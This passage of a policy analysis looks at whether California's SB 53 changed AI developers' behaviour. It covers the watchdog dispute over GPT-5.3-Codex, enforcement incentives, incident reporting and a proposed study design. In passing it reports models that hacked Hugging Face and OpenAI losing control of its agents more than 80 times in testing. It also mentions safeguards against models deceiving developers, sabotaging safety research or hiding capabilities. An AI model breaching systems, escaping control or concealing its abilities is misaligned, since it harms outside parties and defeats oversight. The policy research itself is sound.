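SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so cases where a framework hinders a release are a good place to look for the law's effect. The first public dispute over such a case came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, rated the coding model "high" for cybersecurity risk.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating should have triggered special safeguards and that OpenAI released the model without them. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

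OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

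Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the framework unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with a release.

If SB 53 had constrained this release, we might expect a delay, extra safeguards or a clearer framework beforehand. Instead, the public saw an explanation on the day of release. That explanation could be a small effect of the law, since OpenAI now had a legal reason to show that it was following its framework. But a company facing a watchdog might have offered it without the law. The case is weak evidence against a large effect on this release.

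The argument returned in July, when Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the models that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*). That doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy five months earlier. Nolan's July article calls the framework voluntary, while the February article treated it as binding. Both may be right, because OpenAI adopted a separate compliance document for California between the two articles.

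In February, Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it has acted on the later incidents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes Bonta's August announcement of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and a subpoena to OpenAI in late September.

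The lawsuit followed on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53.

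### How strong is the treatment?

How strongly a law acts on companies depends partly on how likely they think the state is to enforce it:

expected fine = chance of detection × chance of a penalty once detected × size of the fine

A developer might put the chance that a violation is detected at 10% and the chance that a detected violation is penalized at 20%. With SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected fine is $20,000. If Attorney General Bonta then won a first case under the law, the developer might revise the two chances to 30% and 70%. The expected fine would rise about tenfold, to $210,000, with no change to the text of the law.

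Both sums are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI says its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If SB 53 influences decisions about such safeguards, it probably does so less through fines than through embarrassment, pressure from customers, or lawyers who won't sign a false statement.

A lack of penalties is hard to interpret. Every developer may have complied, nobody may have checked, or an investigation may still be secret. The duties may also be so loose that a company can hardly break them. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 basically asks companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. A study that finds no effect in 2026 would show that a new law without a public penalty had little effect, but it would be weak evidence about the same law after a few large fines.

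The lawsuit is also a new confounder, because it raises the legal risk of careless testing whether or not the state ever uses SB 53's penalties. If developers improve their test environments this winter, the nuisance claim would be a serious rival explanation.

### What will become available from 2027

By 1 January 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents that developers report, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. KQED points out that until now developers have had to tell the state about such incidents but not the public.

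Both summaries will be anonymous, so researchers may not be able to follow one company from year to year. The first incident summary may be most useful for showing how much the legal definition leaves out. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the first summary lists, for example, two incidents across all developers, most losses of control evidently fall outside the definition or go unreported.

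The state could make the summaries far more useful without naming anyone. It could give each developer a permanent code, publish the dates when each incident happened and when the developer discovered and reported it, and count the reports that turned out not to meet the definition.

The EU AI Office has fuller records, because signatories of the Code of Practice must send it their framework updates. Its staff could date every change, including changes to unpublished documents, and publish the totals. They could also check whether a developer's private framework improved while its public summary stayed the same. However, most of the files begin when the EU obligations did, so the Office would need to request older internal versions to build a "before" period. In addition, Meta declined to sign the Code, so it doesn't have to follow the Code's schedule.

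New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply mostly to the same companies as SB 53, so they will add few comparison groups. But each law adds a specific duty on a known date, and researchers can test whether that duty changes the behaviour it targets.

The difference in reporting deadlines offers the clearest opportunity to tie a change to a law. From 1 January 2027, one critical safety incident will often require two reports, one in New York within 72 hours and one in California within 15 days. If a developer reports to New York after 3 days and to California after 12, the deadlines are the likely cause of the 9-day difference, because the company and the severity of the incident are the same for both reports.

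Many developers will probably send both reports at the same time. The gap would then be zero even if New York's law had made both reports faster, so a researcher would also need data on California's reporting delays from 2026. Both states require a report within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent, which provides a placebo test. New York's law should shorten the delay for other incidents but not for these urgent ones. If reporting sped up equally for both kinds, a general push for quicker reporting would be a better explanation than the law. The main obstacle may be that too few incidents meet the definition. Quicker reports would also show only that developers respond to deadlines, not that their models are safer.

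Starting in 2028, Illinois's outside audits will allow a test of a different duty. If the audits cover the promises in Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents but not those in their voluntary ones, researchers could compare how often each company keeps each kind. If the companies started keeping only the audited promises more often, that would suggest that the audits work. Someone would have to measure how often they keep both kinds in 2027, before the audits begin, which would require the companies' cooperation.

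### Evidence and verification in the November proposals

California may change its law before any of this work is finished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a partial solution, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims.

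This is a good argument for SB 53 even if nobody can yet measure its effect on safety. But evidence about the risks of AI doesn't by itself show what effect a law had. SB 53 generates information only from the companies it covers and only from the day it took effect, so it provides no comparison group or baseline. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both would help researchers, especially if the state recorded how it sorted and classified each report.

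Governor Newsom's office goes further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), recommending that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state would also widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. In October, the American Enterprise Institute had argued for starting with transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

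Independent checks would give researchers the evidence they lack about what developers do in practice. Common standards would also make developers easier to compare, because each company would no longer be judged against promises it wrote itself. But if the standards apply to all AI companies, as the Governor's office proposes, researchers will have no uncovered developers in California to use for comparison. The best time to collect a baseline is before the standards apply, so a state that wants to know later whether they worked could pay independent testers to start now.

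Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, the same month Illinois's audits start, and researchers would struggle to separate the effects of the two.

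California has already passed two laws on AI verification and auditing, but they will be of limited help in testing a law's effect. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses points out that neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. Companies that volunteer may already be the more careful ones, as with those that signed the Code of Practice.

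### A study that researchers could run now

Researchers could already test whether SB 53 changed what developers disclose by scoring archived documents from the six companies that the law definitely or probably covers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Did SB 53 make developers publish more about catastrophic risk when they release a model? |
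| Units | Major model releases, averaged so that each company counts once before and once after |
| Main indicator | How many of ten risk items that SB 53 calls for are public by the end of release day |
| Comparison | Ten items in the same documents that neither SB 53 nor the EU requires companies to publish |
| Before | 1 January 2024 to 28 September 2025, the day before Newsom signed the law |
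| Left out | 29 September to 31 December 2025 |
| After | 1 January to 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach |
| Placebo test | The same analysis with a pretend law on 1 January 2025, using only releases from before the signing |

The risk items could include the results of tests for biological and cyber risks and whether outside experts took part. The comparison items could cover political bias, factual errors and energy use. After publishing their plan, two people would score archived copies with the dates removed. With ten releases per company, each person would make 1,200 yes-or-no judgements, which is a few weeks' work.

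The estimate is the rise in risk items minus the rise in comparison items. If the companies went from 5 to 7.5 risk items on average and from 4 to 5 comparison items, the estimated effect of SB 53 would be 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 items. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that makes a company more open in general, such as a larger publications team.

With six companies, a test that flips the sign of each company's result has 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so the smallest possible p-value, counting both directions, is 2/64, or about 0.03. The result can be significant at the usual 5% level only if risk items rise by more than comparison items at all six companies. The test assumes that, without the law, each company's result would have been as likely to fall below zero as above it.

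More capable models could make that assumption false, because developers have more to report on the items SB 53 covers when a model has dangerous skills. As a check, researchers could score Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai the same way. Their models have also become more capable, and SB 53 may not bind them. If their scores on the risk items rose just as much, capability would be a better explanation than the law. The EU obligations are another difficulty, since they began only eight weeks before SB 53 was signed and a developer might publish what it had written for the AI Office.

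To find out whether practice also changed, the researchers could ask outside testers how many days they had with each model before release. If disclosures rose but testing time didn't, they could reasonably conclude that SB 53 changed the documents.

The researchers should also state in advance, in the plan, which result would count against an effect. Suppose they decide that one extra item is the smallest effect that matters. An estimate near zero with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +0.7 would then count against an effect of that size. A rise of 1.5 items would also count against an effect if the researchers found a similar rise when they tested the pretend law of January 2025. An interval from −1 to +3 would leave the question open, which is a likely outcome with six companies.
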